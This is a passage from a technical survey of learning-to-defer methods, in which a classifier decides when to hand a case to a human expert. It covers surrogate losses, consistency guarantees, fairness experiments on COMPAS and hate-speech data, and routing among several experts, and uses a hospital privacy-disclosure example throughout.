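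An engineer can also choose which cases to show the human. Charusaie and colleagues keep a set of candidate models of her errors and ask her about the cases where the candidates disagree, because those answers rule out the most candidates. The number of answers needed to get the system's error below $\epsilon$ then grows roughly with $\log(1/\epsilon)$ instead of $1/\epsilon^2$. But the proof assumes that the features predict her errors perfectly and that some classifier and rejector together make no mistakes, which is unlikely for requests like Case C.

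### Accuracy and fairness with simulated decision-makers

Madras and colleagues wanted deferral to make systems fairer as well as more accurate. They used two real datasets. COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants, and the task was to predict whether each would reoffend, without discriminating by race. Heritage Health contains patient records, and the task was to predict an index of other illnesses that is linked to the risk of death, without discriminating by age. For both, they measured unfairness as the average of two differences between groups, one in the rate of false positives and one in the rate of false negatives. In COMPAS, a false positive is a person whom the system wrongly predicts will reoffend, and a false negative is one whom it wrongly predicts won't. Training could include a penalty for this unfairness.

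Records of real people's decisions were hard to obtain, so the researchers simulated the human with a second classifier that had extra information. Its error rate was 24% on COMPAS and 16% on Heritage Health, compared with 29% and 21% for the ordinary model. They then made two worse versions of the simulated human. To make one biased, they reversed the fairness penalty so that training rewarded unequal error rates. To make the other inconsistent, they flipped 30% of the decisions about younger defendants in COMPAS and about men in Heritage Health.

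With the accurate decision-maker, learning to defer gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than rejection learning. Most of the benefit was in fairness, since the decision-maker was already accurate. With the biased decision-maker, the system trained by learning to defer, unlike the one trained by rejection learning, adjusted by deferring less often overall and at different rates for the two groups, which partly offset the bias.

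The inconsistent decision-maker was less accurate overall than the ordinary model, but the best combinations of the two were more accurate than either alone. The system sent more cases from the group on which the decision-maker was reliable and fewer from the other group. On COMPAS, passing on roughly the first 40% of cases improved the system's accuracy. When Madras and colleagues divided the population into four subgroups, the most accurate deferring systems also had the highest accuracy on whichever subgroup did worst.

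The simulation makes deferral look easier than it would be with a real judge. In the COMPAS experiments, the extra information was whether the defendant later committed a violent crime, so the simulated decision-maker knew the right answer for every violent reoffender. No judge could know this when deciding on bail. The experiments show that a system can find and use a large difference between its own abilities and someone else's, but not how large such differences are between real people and models.

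The training method may also be fragile. When Mozannar and Sontag tested their own version of it on the ten kinds of photograph, it almost never deferred to a simulated human who recognised seven or fewer kinds perfectly. During training, the classifier's loss on the training images fell towards zero while the human's stayed the same, so the rejector learned not to defer. The classifier still made mistakes on new images, but the rejector had learned from images the classifier had already fitted.

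### How fair parts can make an unfair whole

Mozannar and Sontag also ran an experiment on hate speech, in which deferral made the system more accurate but less fair. They used 24,783 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. Another program estimated whether each tweet was in African-American English (AAE). They measured unfairness as the gap between AAE and other tweets in the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless tweets that the system flagged as hateful or offensive. The simulated human labelled tweets in both dialects correctly with probability 0.9.

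| Who decides | Accuracy | Gap in false-positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 88.26% | 0.226 |
| Simulated human alone | 89.76% | 0.03 |
| Confidence-based combination | 93.22% | 0.449 |
| Jointly trained combination | 93.36% | 0.294 |

The human treated the two groups almost equally, with a gap of 0.03, while the classifier alone had a gap of 0.226. The confidence-based combination had about twice the classifier's gap, although one might expect it to fall between the two.

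For example, suppose there are 100 harmless tweets from each of two groups. The classifier wrongly flags 10 in each group, and the human would wrongly flag 12% of any batch, so neither has a gap between the groups. In the first group, the classifier has a 10% chance of error on every tweet. In the second, all 10 errors fall among 25 difficult tweets, so its chance of error on those is 40%. The deferral rule hands over a tweet when the classifier's chance of error is higher than the human's 12%. It therefore keeps every tweet from the first group and hands over the 25 difficult ones from the second, of which the human wrongly flags 3.

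| | Classifier alone | Human alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 10% | 12% | 10% |
| Second group | 10% | 12% | 3% |
| Gap | 0 points | 0 points | 7 points |

A false-positive rate for the classifier or the human alone is an average over all the tweets in a group. The combined system uses each of them on only some of those tweets, and how it divides the tweets can differ between groups. It defers to the human on tweets from the second group where the classifier is weak, but it defers on none from the first group because the classifier's errors there are hard to distinguish from its correct predictions.

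Nobody in this example is worse off than with the classifier alone, and total false positives fall from 20 to 13. The result is unfair if fairness requires equal error rates, but not if it requires only that no group loses by the change. The gap in the hate-speech experiment could have widened either because the system flagged more harmless AAE tweets or because it flagged fewer harmless tweets in other dialects.

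A less fair human can also lead to a fairer combined system. Mozannar and Sontag tested a human who was right with a probability of 0.9 on AAE tweets but only 0.75 on the rest. This human's gap was 0.084, larger than the first human's, yet the gap for the confidence-based combination fell to 0.15. A likely reason is that the rejector gained less from sending tweets in other dialects to this human, so AAE tweets got more of the human help. Joint training did not reliably reduce the gap. With the fair human, its gap was smaller than that of the confidence-based combination, but with this one it was larger, at 0.231.

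So to establish that its assistant is fair, a hospital has to test the whole system, with the rejector it intends to use, rather than check the classifier and the privacy officer separately. Existing tests often don't cover the whole system. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) points out that fairness benchmarks for medical imaging leave out deferral and human-AI collaboration.

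A designer can instead build a limit on the gap into the deferral rule. Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, derive the best rule under such limits. The system's options are the classifier's possible answers and handing the case over. For a single limit, the rule amounts to scoring each option by its chance of being right minus a multiple of what it adds to the gap, then picking the option with the highest score. On COMPAS and a dataset about income, their method kept closer to the limits than the methods they compared it with. In its simplest form, though, the rule uses each person's group as an input, so it can treat two cases differently when only the group differs.

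Their framework also covers a limit on how many cases the human can take. They prove that finding the best nonrandom rule under this limit is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every such problem quickly. The difficulty is like that of packing a knapsack, where a large item may leave a gap that nothing else fits. Finding the best rule is much easier if the rule can send some cases to the human with a probability between 0 and 1. But chance would then determine whether the privacy officer or the model answers some requests, and two people with identical requests could get different answers.

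## Training losses and what consistency guarantees

The deferral rule compares two unknown probabilities, so an engineer trains the classifier and the rejector on past cases. The system loss is hard to minimise directly because, like the loss in rejection learning, it counts errors and so provides no useful gradient for training. Deferral adds a further difficulty because the classifier's errors count only on cases that the rejector keeps, so the best classifier and the best rejector depend on each other. Engineers therefore minimise a surrogate loss instead. Since 2020, researchers have proposed a series of surrogates, most of them intended to fix a fault in an earlier one.

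### Deferral as an extra answer

Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more possible answer. If there are $K$ answers, the network has $K+1$ outputs, $g_1,\dots,g_K$ and $g_\perp$, where $\perp$ stands for "defer". The usual softmax formula turns the outputs into positive scores that add up to 1:

$$s_k=\frac{e^{g_k}}{\sum_j e^{g_j}}.$$

The system picks the option with the highest score. If that option is "defer", the human decides.

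Ordinary classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss, $-\log s_y$, which is 0 when the target label has a score of 1 and grows without limit as that score approaches 0. With deferral, a past case can have two right options. The target label is always right, and "defer" is right too if the human answered correctly. The new loss has a term for each:

$$L_{CE}=-\log s_y-\mathbb{1}[m=y]\log s_\perp.$$

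The symbol $\mathbb{1}[m=y]$ equals 1 if the human was right and 0 if she was wrong.

To see where this loss leads, take all cases with the same recorded features. Write $\eta_k$ for the probability that the target label is $k$, and $q$ for the human's chance of being right, as before. The average loss over these cases is

$$-\sum_k \eta_k\log s_k-q\log s_\perp.$$

The weights $\eta_k$ add up to 1, so all the weights together add up to $1+q$. Because the scores have to add up to 1, the average loss is lowest when each score is proportional to its weight:

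$$s_k=\frac{\eta_k}{1+q},\qquad s_\perp=\frac{q}{1+q}.$$

The denominators are equal, so "defer" has the highest score exactly when $q$ is larger than every $\eta_k$, which is the deferral rule. The best scores for the hospital with its privacy officer are as follows.

| Case | "Disclose" | "Withhold" | "Defer" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: an employer's request | 0.02 | 0.495 | 0.490 | The model withholds |
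| B: a relative asking about a heritable condition | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.39 | The model discloses |
| C: a threat to an identified person | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.375 | The officer decides |

Mozannar and Sontag also derive the loss from a more general formula for options with different costs. If option $i$ costs $c(i)$ on a given case, the formula weights $-\log s_i$ by the highest cost of any option on that case minus $c(i)$. With 0-1 costs, wrong options get weight 0 and right options get weight 1, so the formula reduces to $L_{CE}$.

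The method is cheap to adopt, because an engineer only has to add one output to an existing network and change the loss. The loss is also convex in the outputs, so it has no false minimum in which training could get stuck if it adjusted the outputs directly. (Training a neural network adjusts the weights behind the outputs, and there the loss isn't convex.)

Setting $\alpha$ below 1 reduces the weight of the target label when the human was right, but only $\alpha=1$ leads to the deferral rule in general. Suppose the officer is right 65% of the time on requests like Case B, whichever answer is correct. At $\alpha=0.5$ the weights become 0.47 for "disclose", 0.20 for "withhold" and 0.65 for "defer". Because "defer" has the largest weight, the system hands Case B to the officer, although the classifier is more likely to be right.

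### Tests with simulated humans

Mozannar and Sontag's main test used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs of ten kinds of object, of which 50,000 are for training. They deliberately used a weakened classifier, which was right on 90.47% of the test images on its own. A program stood in for the human. It recognised the first $k$ kinds perfectly and guessed at random on the rest. The table gives system accuracy in percent for several values of $k$. The figures for the human alone follow from this definition.

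| Kinds recognised | Human alone | $L_{CE}$, $\alpha=1$ | $L_{CE}$, $\alpha=0.5$ | Confidence score method | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 90.41 | 90.92 | 90.47 | 90.40 |
| 3 | 37 | 91.47 | 91.94 | 90.71 | 90.40 |
| 5 | 55 | 93.40 | 93.66 | 92.52 | 90.40 |
| 7 | 73 | 96.49 | 97.11 | 95.50 | 90.40 |
| 9 | 91 | 97.70 | 99.00 | 98.05 | 95.09 |

A human who is right on only 55% of images still raises the system's accuracy by about three points, because the system can learn which images she recognises. Setting $\alpha=0.5$ worked better than $\alpha=1$ for every $k$ from 1 to 9, even though only $\alpha=1$ has a consistency guarantee. Mozannar and Sontag explain that a lower $\alpha$ makes the system defer whenever the human is right, which suits a human who is perfect on some images and useless on others.

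They also tested a rejector trained only to recognise the human's $k$ kinds of object. This policy would be optimal with a perfect classifier and unlimited data. In the test it reached only 90.64% at $k=5$, because it didn't use the classifier's confidence.

The last column of the table shows the version of Madras and colleagues' method that almost never deferred. It treats the classifier and the human as a mixture of two experts. Write $\rho$ for the rejector's probability of deferring and $\tilde s_y$ for the classifier's score for the target label among the real answers. The loss is

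$$L_{mix}=-(1-\rho)\log\tilde s_y+\rho\,\mathbb{1}[m\neq y].$$

The rejector stopped deferring because, once the classifier has memorised the training images, the first term of the formula is 0 and deferring can only add to the loss. When the human recognised eight or nine kinds, the system performed best about halfway through training, but by the end the rejector had again stopped deferring. $L_{CE}$ avoids this problem because each case that the human got right adds $-\log s_\perp$ to the loss, however well the classifier fits the label.

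The system trained jointly with $L_{CE}$ deferred less as more training data improved its classifier, while the confidence score method deferred roughly the same share throughout. With 1,000 training images and $k=5$, the jointly trained system kept only 26% of the test images for its classifier, which got 63% of them right. The confidence score method kept 69% and got 50% of them right. With all 50,000 images, both kept about 72%.

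Mozannar and Sontag also ran a test using labels from real people. CIFAR10H records about fifty online workers' labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and they simulated an average worker by drawing one of these labels at random for each image. The simulated worker was right 95.22% of the time, but accuracy varied with the kind of object. It was 91.0% on cats, for example, and 97.8% on horses. Only 5,000 of the training images had these labels, so they trained a model to predict when the worker would be wrong and used its predictions for the other 50,000.

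| Method | System accuracy | Coverage | Classifier on kept images | Human on deferred images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_{CE}$ with filled-in answers | 96.29% | 51.67% | 99.2% | 93.18% |
| $L_{CE}$ in two steps, without filling in | 96.03% | 60.81% | 98.11% | 92.77% |
| Confidence score method | 95.09% | 79.48% | 96.09% | 90.94% |

The best system was about one percentage point more accurate than the worker alone and deferred half the images to her. The confidence score method was slightly less accurate than she was. Her accuracy on deferred images was lower than her average because many images that are hard for the classifier are also hard for people. The labels came from real people, but nobody in this test worked with a deferral system. A random draw from fifty people's labels also doesn't reflect the individual strengths that one radiologist or privacy officer might have.

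### What consistency promises

Mozannar and Sontag proved that $L_{CE}$ is Bayes-consistent. This means that the system would follow the deferral rule if training could choose from all possible functions and reached the lowest average loss over the whole population of cases.

The consistency guarantee holds only if the model class is rich enough. With a small class, the best scores for one case may conflict with the best scores for another, so training has to compromise. Mozannar and colleagues stress that Bayes consistency guarantees nothing for linear functions, so training with a consistent loss can fail badly even when a perfect linear solution exists.

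Consistency concerns the average over the population, but an engineer has only a sample, which also has to be large enough. Mozannar and Sontag bound the extra error from learning on a sample. Their bound has more terms than the corresponding one for rejection learning, which they take as evidence that deferral needs more data.

The cases must also keep coming from the same distribution, and the human must behave as she did in the training data. If a new privacy officer takes over, $q$ changes and the guarantee no longer applies.

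Finally, consistency doesn't guarantee that the target labels are right. If the hospital used the privacy officer's own past rulings as target labels, she would count as right on every request by definition, so $q$ would be 1, and a system that handed her every request would satisfy the theorem.

Realizable H-consistency is a different guarantee, which applies to a limited model class $H$ and doesn't require the class of all functions. If $H$ contains a classifier and a rejector that together make no errors, minimising the surrogate within $H$ finds such a pair. This condition is demanding. No such pair exists for the hospital, because requests like Case C can have identical features and different target labels, and the officer is wrong on 40% of these requests.

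That leaves out the most common situation, a limited class with no perfect solution. Mozannar and Sontag cite a result from ordinary classification showing that when even the best linear rule makes some errors, minimising a convex surrogate can lead to a linear rule with a far higher error rate.

### Probability estimates above 1

An engineer may want to know the human's chance of being right, and not just whether to defer. The hospital would need it to add a consultation fee later, or to notice that neither the model nor the officer is good enough. Solving $s_\perp=q/(1+q)$ for $q$ gives the estimate

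$$\hat q=\frac{s_\perp}{1-s_\perp}.$$

In Case C this is 0.375/0.625 = 0.60, the correct value. At the exact optimum, $s_\perp$ is never above 0.5. But a network trained on limited data can output any score between 0 and 1, and a score of 0.6 gives an estimate of 1.5, which is not a probability.

Verma and Nalisnick (2022) proposed a loss that rules this out in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*. It treats each option as a separate yes-or-no question. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, give a formula that comes to the following, where $\phi(t)=\log(1+e^{-t})$:

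$$L_{OvA}=\phi(g_y)+\sum_{k\neq y}\phi(-g_k)+\begin{cases}\phi(g_\perp)&\text{if } m=y\\ \phi(-g_\perp)&\text{if } m\neq y.\end{cases}$$

The sum covers only the real answers. The last term trains $g_\perp$ as an ordinary binary classifier that predicts whether the human is right. The estimate of $q$ is $1/(1+e^{-g_\perp})$, which lies between 0 and 1. At the optimum in Case C, the estimates are 0.55 and 0.45 for the two answers and 0.60 for $q$, so the system defers. In Case B they are 0.70, 0.30 and 0.65, so it answers.

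This loss is also Bayes-consistent, but its estimates for the answers no longer have to add up to 1, so a network could give "disclose" 0.7 and "withhold" 0.5. Mao, Mohri and Zhong note that Cao and colleagues later found a modified softmax that also gives valid probabilities.

Mozannar and colleagues compared the one-versus-all loss with $L_{CE}$ on twelve tasks. The one-versus-all loss had higher system accuracy on nine tasks, the same accuracy on two and lower accuracy on one. The largest gain was 2.7 percentage points.

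### Underfitting and post-hoc training

A consistent loss can still train a poor classifier, and a consultation fee makes this more likely. Suppose each consultation costs 0.1 and the human got a training case wrong. Deferring on that case then costs 1.1, a wrong answer from the classifier costs 1, and the right answer costs 0. The general cost formula gives the right answer a weight of 1.1, each wrong answer a weight of 0.1, and "defer" a weight of 0.

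With two possible answers this does little harm, since the best score for the right answer is 1.1/1.2, or 0.92. With 100 possible answers, the 99 wrong ones have a combined weight of 9.9, so the best score for the right answer is only 1.1/11, or 0.10. That is still the highest score, so the loss remains consistent. But much of the training goes into spreading score across wrong answers, and the classifier may underfit, meaning it fits even its training cases poorly.

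Mao, Mohri and Zhong list Narasimhan and colleagues (2022) among the researchers who repair this with post-hoc training. As in two-stage rejection learning, an engineer keeps a finished classifier fixed and trains only the rejector. The fee affects only the rejector, so it can't distort the classifier. If $a(x)$ is the chance that the fixed classifier is right and $c$ is the fee, the best rejector hands over a case when

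$$q(x)-a(x)\ge c.$$

This is the deferral rule with the actual classifier in place of an ideal one. Soen and colleagues describe a simple way to learn it. They score each past case 1 if only the classifier was right, −1 if only the human was right, and 0 otherwise. A model trained to predict the average score for a given $x$ estimates $a(x)-q(x)$, and the system defers when the estimate is $-c$ or lower.

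With post-hoc training, the classifier doesn't learn to specialize in the cases the human can't handle. But a hospital can replace the rejector without changing the classifier when a new privacy officer starts.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong also describe a generalisation of $L_{CE}$ that keeps joint training, taken from another 2024 paper by Mao and colleagues. This version scales the cost of deferring on a case, $c(x,y)$, to between 0 and 1 and gives "defer" a weight of $1-c(x,y)$. Wrong answers get no weight, so it doesn't spread score across them.

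### Why perfect linear systems are hard to find

Without deferral, an algorithm can quickly find a linear classifier that makes no errors whenever one exists. Mozannar and colleagues proved that, unless NP = RP, no polynomial-time algorithm can do the same for a linear classifier paired with a linear rejector. When an error-free pair exists, no such algorithm can always find a pair with an error rate even slightly below 50%. NP = RP would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for a large class of problems that most computer scientists consider intractable.

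The proof assumes a human who always gives the same answer, such as a privacy officer who answers "withhold" in every case. The system then discloses only if the rejector keeps the case and the classifier outputs "disclose". Both conditions are linear, so finding the rejector and classifier amounts to finding two linear conditions that both hold on exactly the cases where disclosure is correct. Khot and Saket had shown in 2011 that this problem is hard. The result concerns worst-case data, so an algorithm may still do well on a hospital's actual data.

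For small problems, an engineer can minimise the number of training errors exactly. Mozannar and colleagues wrote the task as a mixed-integer linear program, a type of optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers and every formula is linear. For training case $i$, let $t_i=1$ if the classifier is wrong and $r_i=1$ if the rejector hands the case over. The classifier's error counts only if $t_i=1$ and $r_i=0$, which is the product $(1-r_i)t_i$. A product of variables isn't linear, but for zeros and ones it equals $\max(0,t_i-r_i)$. The program therefore minimises

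$$\sum_i\big(\phi_i+r_i\,\mathbb{1}[m_i\neq y_i]\big)\quad\text{with}\quad \phi_i\ge t_i-r_i,\ \ \phi_i\ge 0,$$

together with constraints that tie $t_i$ and $r_i$ to linear functions of the features. Commercial software can solve it. A limit on the share of cases the officer receives, or a requirement of equal error rates for two groups, is just another linear constraint. The main drawback is time, because the program has two whole-number variables for every training case.

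In one simulation with 1,000 training cases and no perfect solution, the lowest possible error rate was about 7.5%. The exact program reached 11.2%, compared with 21.4% for $L_{CE}$, the best of the earlier methods. Its error was still above the minimum because the program was fitted to a sample, and exact optimisation can't remove that source of error.

### A surrogate that accepts either option

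Mozannar and colleagues also designed a surrogate that scales to larger problems. They traced part of the earlier failures to how $L_{CE}$ treats cases that the human got right. On such a case, $L_{CE}$ is lowest when the target label and "defer" each have a score of 0.5. If "defer" instead has a score of 0.99 and the target label 0.005, the system still handles the case correctly by deferring, but the loss rises from 1.39 to 5.31 because the classifier doesn't fit a label it will never have to give. Fitting such cases may make a linear classifier less accurate on the cases it keeps.

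Their realizable surrogate adds the two scores before taking the logarithm:

$$L_{RS}=-2\log\big(s_y+\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,s_\perp\big).$$

In the same example, the loss is only 0.01. If the human was right, the system can give the target label or defer without penalty. If she was wrong, the loss is twice the ordinary cross-entropy.

The proof of realizable H-consistency first bounds the loss from each error. If the human was right but the system gave a wrong answer, that answer has the highest score, so the target label and "defer" have a combined score of at most 2/3, and the loss is at least $-2\log(2/3)$, or 0.81. If the human was wrong, the loss from an error is even larger. Every error therefore adds at least 0.81 to the total loss. If a system makes no errors, multiplying all its outputs by a larger and larger number brings the score of the option it chooses toward 1 and the loss toward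 0. The lowest possible average loss is therefore 0, and a system that reaches it can't make errors. The argument requires the model class to include these multiplied outputs, as linear functions and common neural networks do.

However, $L_{RS}$ isn't convex, so training could get stuck. A convex surrogate with this guarantee for linear functions would contradict the hardness result, because an algorithm could minimise it quickly. Mozannar and colleagues found that ordinary training still reached zero training error in their simulations.

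The surrogate losses were compared on artificial data and on datasets with recorded human answers. The table shows some of the system accuracies, in percent. The last column gives results for a plain threshold on the classifier's confidence.

| Data | $L_{CE}$ | One-versus-all | $L_{RS}$ | Mixture of experts | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, perfect linear pair exists | 89.1 | 91.8 | 97.9 | 99.2 | 88.2 |
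| Artificial, no perfect pair | 82.8 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 77.4 | 79.7 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 66.8 | 68.2 | 67.0 | 66.3 | 67.8 |
| CIFAR10H (photographs) | 96.0 | 96.3 | 96.9 | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Hate speech | 91.3 | 91.9 | 92.4 | 90.7 | 92.6 |
| Very noisy photographs | 70.7 | 73.2 | 75.5 | 60.4 | 75.6 |

The mixture-of-experts loss never learned to defer on CIFAR-10, but it had the best result where a perfect linear pair existed. It is realizable H-consistent but not Bayes-consistent, and it lost its advantage when there was no perfect pair. $L_{RS}$ did much better than $L_{CE}$ on the artificial data. On the real data the differences were mostly small, and the confidence threshold, which doesn't model the human case by case, did best on two of the four datasets shown.

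For these tests, Mozannar and colleagues mixed $L_{RS}$ with ordinary cross-entropy so that the classifier could also learn from cases it would hand over. The mixed loss no longer has the consistency guarantee. They recommend trying the confidence score method first, and using $L_{RS}$ especially when the model has to be small.

### Both guarantees in one loss

Mozannar and colleagues could neither prove nor disprove that $L_{RS}$ is Bayes-consistent, and they left open whether any surrogate could have both guarantees. Mao, Mohri and Zhong answered with a family of losses. For a decreasing function $\Psi$, the loss on a case is $\Psi(s_y)$ if the human was wrong and $\Psi(s_y+s_\perp)$ if she was right. Choosing $\Psi(t)=-\log t$ gives half of $L_{RS}$, while $\Psi(t)=1-t$ gives

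$$L=1-s_y-\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,s_\perp.$$

It is easy to check that this second version is Bayes-consistent. Its average over cases with the same features is

$$1-\sum_k\eta_k s_k-q\,s_\perp,$$

which is the error rate of a system that picks each option at random with a probability equal to its score. The average is lowest when the option most likely to be right has all the score. In Case C it is $1-0.55s_{\text{disclose}}-0.45s_{\text{withhold}}-0.60s_\perp$, so the whole score should go to "defer". The same kind of argument as for $L_{RS}$ shows that this version is also realizable H-consistent.

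The loss also has a guarantee called an H-consistency bound, which limits how much worse the system can be than the best system when training stops short of the minimum. With $n$ possible answers plus the option to defer, the system chooses the option with the highest of $n+1$ scores. The scores sum to 1, so the highest is at least $1/(n+1)$. If the chosen option is worse than the best one by some amount, the loss exceeds its minimum by at least $1/(n+1)$ of that amount. The excess error is therefore at most $n+1$ times the excess loss. For the hospital's two answers, an excess loss of 0.01 means at most 3 extra errors per 100 cases.

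For a limited model class, the bound includes correction terms for the minimizability gap. The gap is the difference between the lowest average loss that a single function in the class can reach and the lowest average loss possible if a different function could be chosen for each case. When no single line fits two groups, the gap is large and the bound may be uninformative. Mao, Mohri and Zhong point out that in learning to defer, unlike in ordinary classification, an H-consistency bound doesn't imply realizable H-consistency. $L_{CE}$ has such a bound but still fails on problems with a perfect linear solution.

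Mao, Mohri and Zhong also state that the logarithmic version, $L_{RS}$, is Bayes-consistent when the cost of deferring is the human's error. A calculation on Case C contradicts this for a human with extra information. Suppose the privacy officer is right 60% of the time, whichever answer is correct. Leaving out the factor of 2, the average loss is

$$-0.22\log s_d-0.33\log(s_d+s_\perp)-0.18\log s_w-0.27\log(s_w+s_\perp),$$

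where $d$ is "disclose" and $w$ is "withhold". For example, 0.22 is the chance that "disclose" is right and the officer is wrong. The minimum is at about 0.45 for "disclose", 0.35 for "withhold" and 0.20 for "defer". The system keeps the case, although the officer is more likely to be right.

Their proof assumes a human whose answer depends only on the recorded features, which doesn't describe the officer. But the problem also arises under that assumption. Suppose a human always answers "disclose" to requests like Case C. The loss is lowest when "withhold" has a score of 0.45 and the other two options share 0.55 in any proportion. If they get 0.275 each, "withhold" has the highest score, and the system gives the answer less likely to be right. So $L_{RS}$ doesn't seem to have both guarantees, although the version with $\Psi(t)=1-t$ does.

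With the second version, changing the outputs slightly has almost no effect on the loss when the score for the right option is close to 0, so training gets little direction on the cases the system gets most badly wrong. Mao, Mohri and Zhong also tested a compromise between the two versions, $\Psi(t)=(1-t^{0.7})/0.7$.

Their experiments don't show that the choice of loss matters much. They compared six losses on three datasets, with three runs each. System accuracy ranged from 91.6% to 92.2% on hate speech, from 66.0% to 66.8% on COMPAS and from 96.3% to 96.8% on CIFAR10H. Most of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs of the same method.

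### Learning where each party does well

Soen and colleagues (2026) return to post-hoc training, with a fixed classifier and a rejector that an engineer can adjust without retraining. They imagine two reweighted versions of the data. One gives more weight to cases that the classifier handles well, and the other to cases that the human or model receiving deferred cases handles well. The system defers a new case if it is more typical of the second version than of the first. This comparison depends on the ratio of the two densities, which gives density-ratio losses their name.

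Estimating this ratio is the same as training a model to tell the two versions apart. Let $u(x)$ be the model's probability that a case came from the classifier's version. Let $\ell_h$ and $\ell_m$ be the losses of the classifier and the human on a past case, and let $\gamma$ be a positive number that controls how strongly errors reduce a case's weight. With a logarithmic loss, one of the options that the theory allows, training minimises the average of

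$$-e^{-\ell_h/\gamma}\log u(x)-e^{-\ell_m/\gamma}\log\big(1-u(x)\big).$$

With 0-1 losses and $\gamma=0.5$, a right answer has weight 1 and a wrong answer has weight $e^{-2}$, or 0.135. In Case C, the average weight is 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.135 = 0.61 for the classifier and 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.135 = 0.65 for the privacy officer. The best $u$ is the classifier's share of the total, 0.48. This is below 0.5, so the officer gets the case. In Case B, the share is 0.515, so the classifier keeps the case.

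Soen and colleagues prove that, for the 0-1 loss and a chosen consultation fee, the method is exactly consistent, meaning that it leads to the best rejector for the fixed classifier. If the fee isn't zero, the classifier and the human need different values of $\gamma$. For other losses, Soen and colleagues prove only a bound with a remaining gap. The gap disappears in special cases, such as when the features determine the target label. The guarantee holds for only one fee at a time. An engineer can change how often the system defers by moving the threshold on $u$, but the theorem doesn't cover the whole range of thresholds.

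The experiments used neural networks in place of people. A smaller image classifier usually deferred to a larger one on CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object, and on medical images. The researchers also corrupted the data by flipping labels, making some kinds of image rare, or limiting the receiving network to a specialty. The methods performed similarly on clean data. On corrupted data, the density-ratio losses were usually among the best, but the simple method that predicts the difference in correctness beat them on CIFAR-100 with rare kinds of image and on skin images with a specialist network. On tissue images with a specialist network, the simple method failed badly and one of the two density-ratio losses also lost accuracy.

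## Choosing among several humans

A hospital with both a privacy officer and an ethicist has to decide who receives a case as well as whether to hand it over. The deferral rule extends easily to this choice. Write $q_j(x)$ for the chance that person $j$ is right on a case and $c_j(x)$ for the fee for consulting her. The model's expected cost is still $1-p(x)$, and person $j$'s is

$$1-q_j(x)+c_j(x).$$

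The system gives the case to whichever party has the lowest expected loss. Suppose consulting the privacy officer adds nothing to the loss and each consultation with the ethicist adds 0.1.

| Case | Model | Privacy officer | Ethicist | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: an employer's request | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.14 | Model |
| B: a relative asking about a heritable condition | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25 | Ethicist |
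| C: a threat to an identified person | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 | Ethicist |

Expected errors over the three cases fall to 0.38, compared with 0.73 when only the officer was available, and the two fees bring the total cost to 0.58. The officer receives no cases, although consulting her is free and she does better than the model on Case C. If the ethicist's fee rose above 0.15, Case B would go back to the model, and if it rose above 0.20, Case C would go to the officer.

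### Training with several people

The cross-entropy loss for one human extends in the same way. Each person gets her own "defer" output, with a score $s_{\perp j}$, and her own term in the loss:

$$L=-\log s_y-\sum_j \mathbb{1}[m_j=y]\,\log s_{\perp j}.$$

Verma and colleagues proposed this loss in 2023 and showed that it is Bayes-consistent. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) derives it as one of a larger family of losses, in which each person's term has a weight of 1 minus the cost of deferring to that person.

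The weights require costs between 0 and 1, but a wrong answer from the ethicist costs 1.1, including her fee. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides a person's costs by their highest possible value, here 1.1, while an error by the classifier still costs 1. This slightly understates the ethicist's cost. In Case B, it falls from 0.25 to 0.23, which doesn't change the decision. But if her true cost were 0.32, it would fall to 0.29, and she would wrongly get the case instead of the model, whose cost is 0.30.

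The guarantees weaken as the number of people grows. For a rich enough model class and $n_e$ people, Mao and colleagues' bound limits the system's excess deferral loss to $\sqrt{2}\,(n_e+1)$ times the square root of its excess training loss. If training stops 0.0001 above the lowest possible training loss, the bound allows about 4 extra errors per 100 cases with two people and 14 with nine.

Adding more people can also make the classifier underfit. If ten people all label a training case correctly, the loss is lowest when the target label and the ten "defer" options each have a score of 1/11, or about 0.09. Training therefore stops raising the label's score at about 0.09 on the easy cases that the classifier should learn to handle itself.

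Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) note that neither of these earlier multi-expert losses is realizable H-consistent, so training may miss an error-free system even when the model class contains one. They propose a new family of losses that do have this guarantee. When costs are simply errors, the member for which they also prove Bayes consistency reduces to

$$L=1-s_y-\sum_j \mathbb{1}[m_j=y]\,s_{\perp j}.$$

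This is 1 minus the total score of all the options that would lead to a right answer. It doesn't depend on how those options divide the score, so ten accurate colleagues no longer keep the label's score low.

The logarithmic version finds error-free systems with one human but fails with several. If two people are right on a case, the general formula contains the term $+\log s_y$, which falls without limit as the label's score approaches 0. Training could then keep lowering the loss even while a wrong answer has the highest score. Mao and colleagues exclude this version by adding a condition on the loss.

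All these formulas have a term for each person on each training case, so an engineer needs to know whether each person would have been right on every case, but few workplaces have such records.

### A test with crowdworkers

Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, collected labels from real people to test routing. They paid 170 workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge whether 1,471 Twitter posts contained threats, insults or profanity. About ten workers labelled each post. The target labels came from an earlier dataset.

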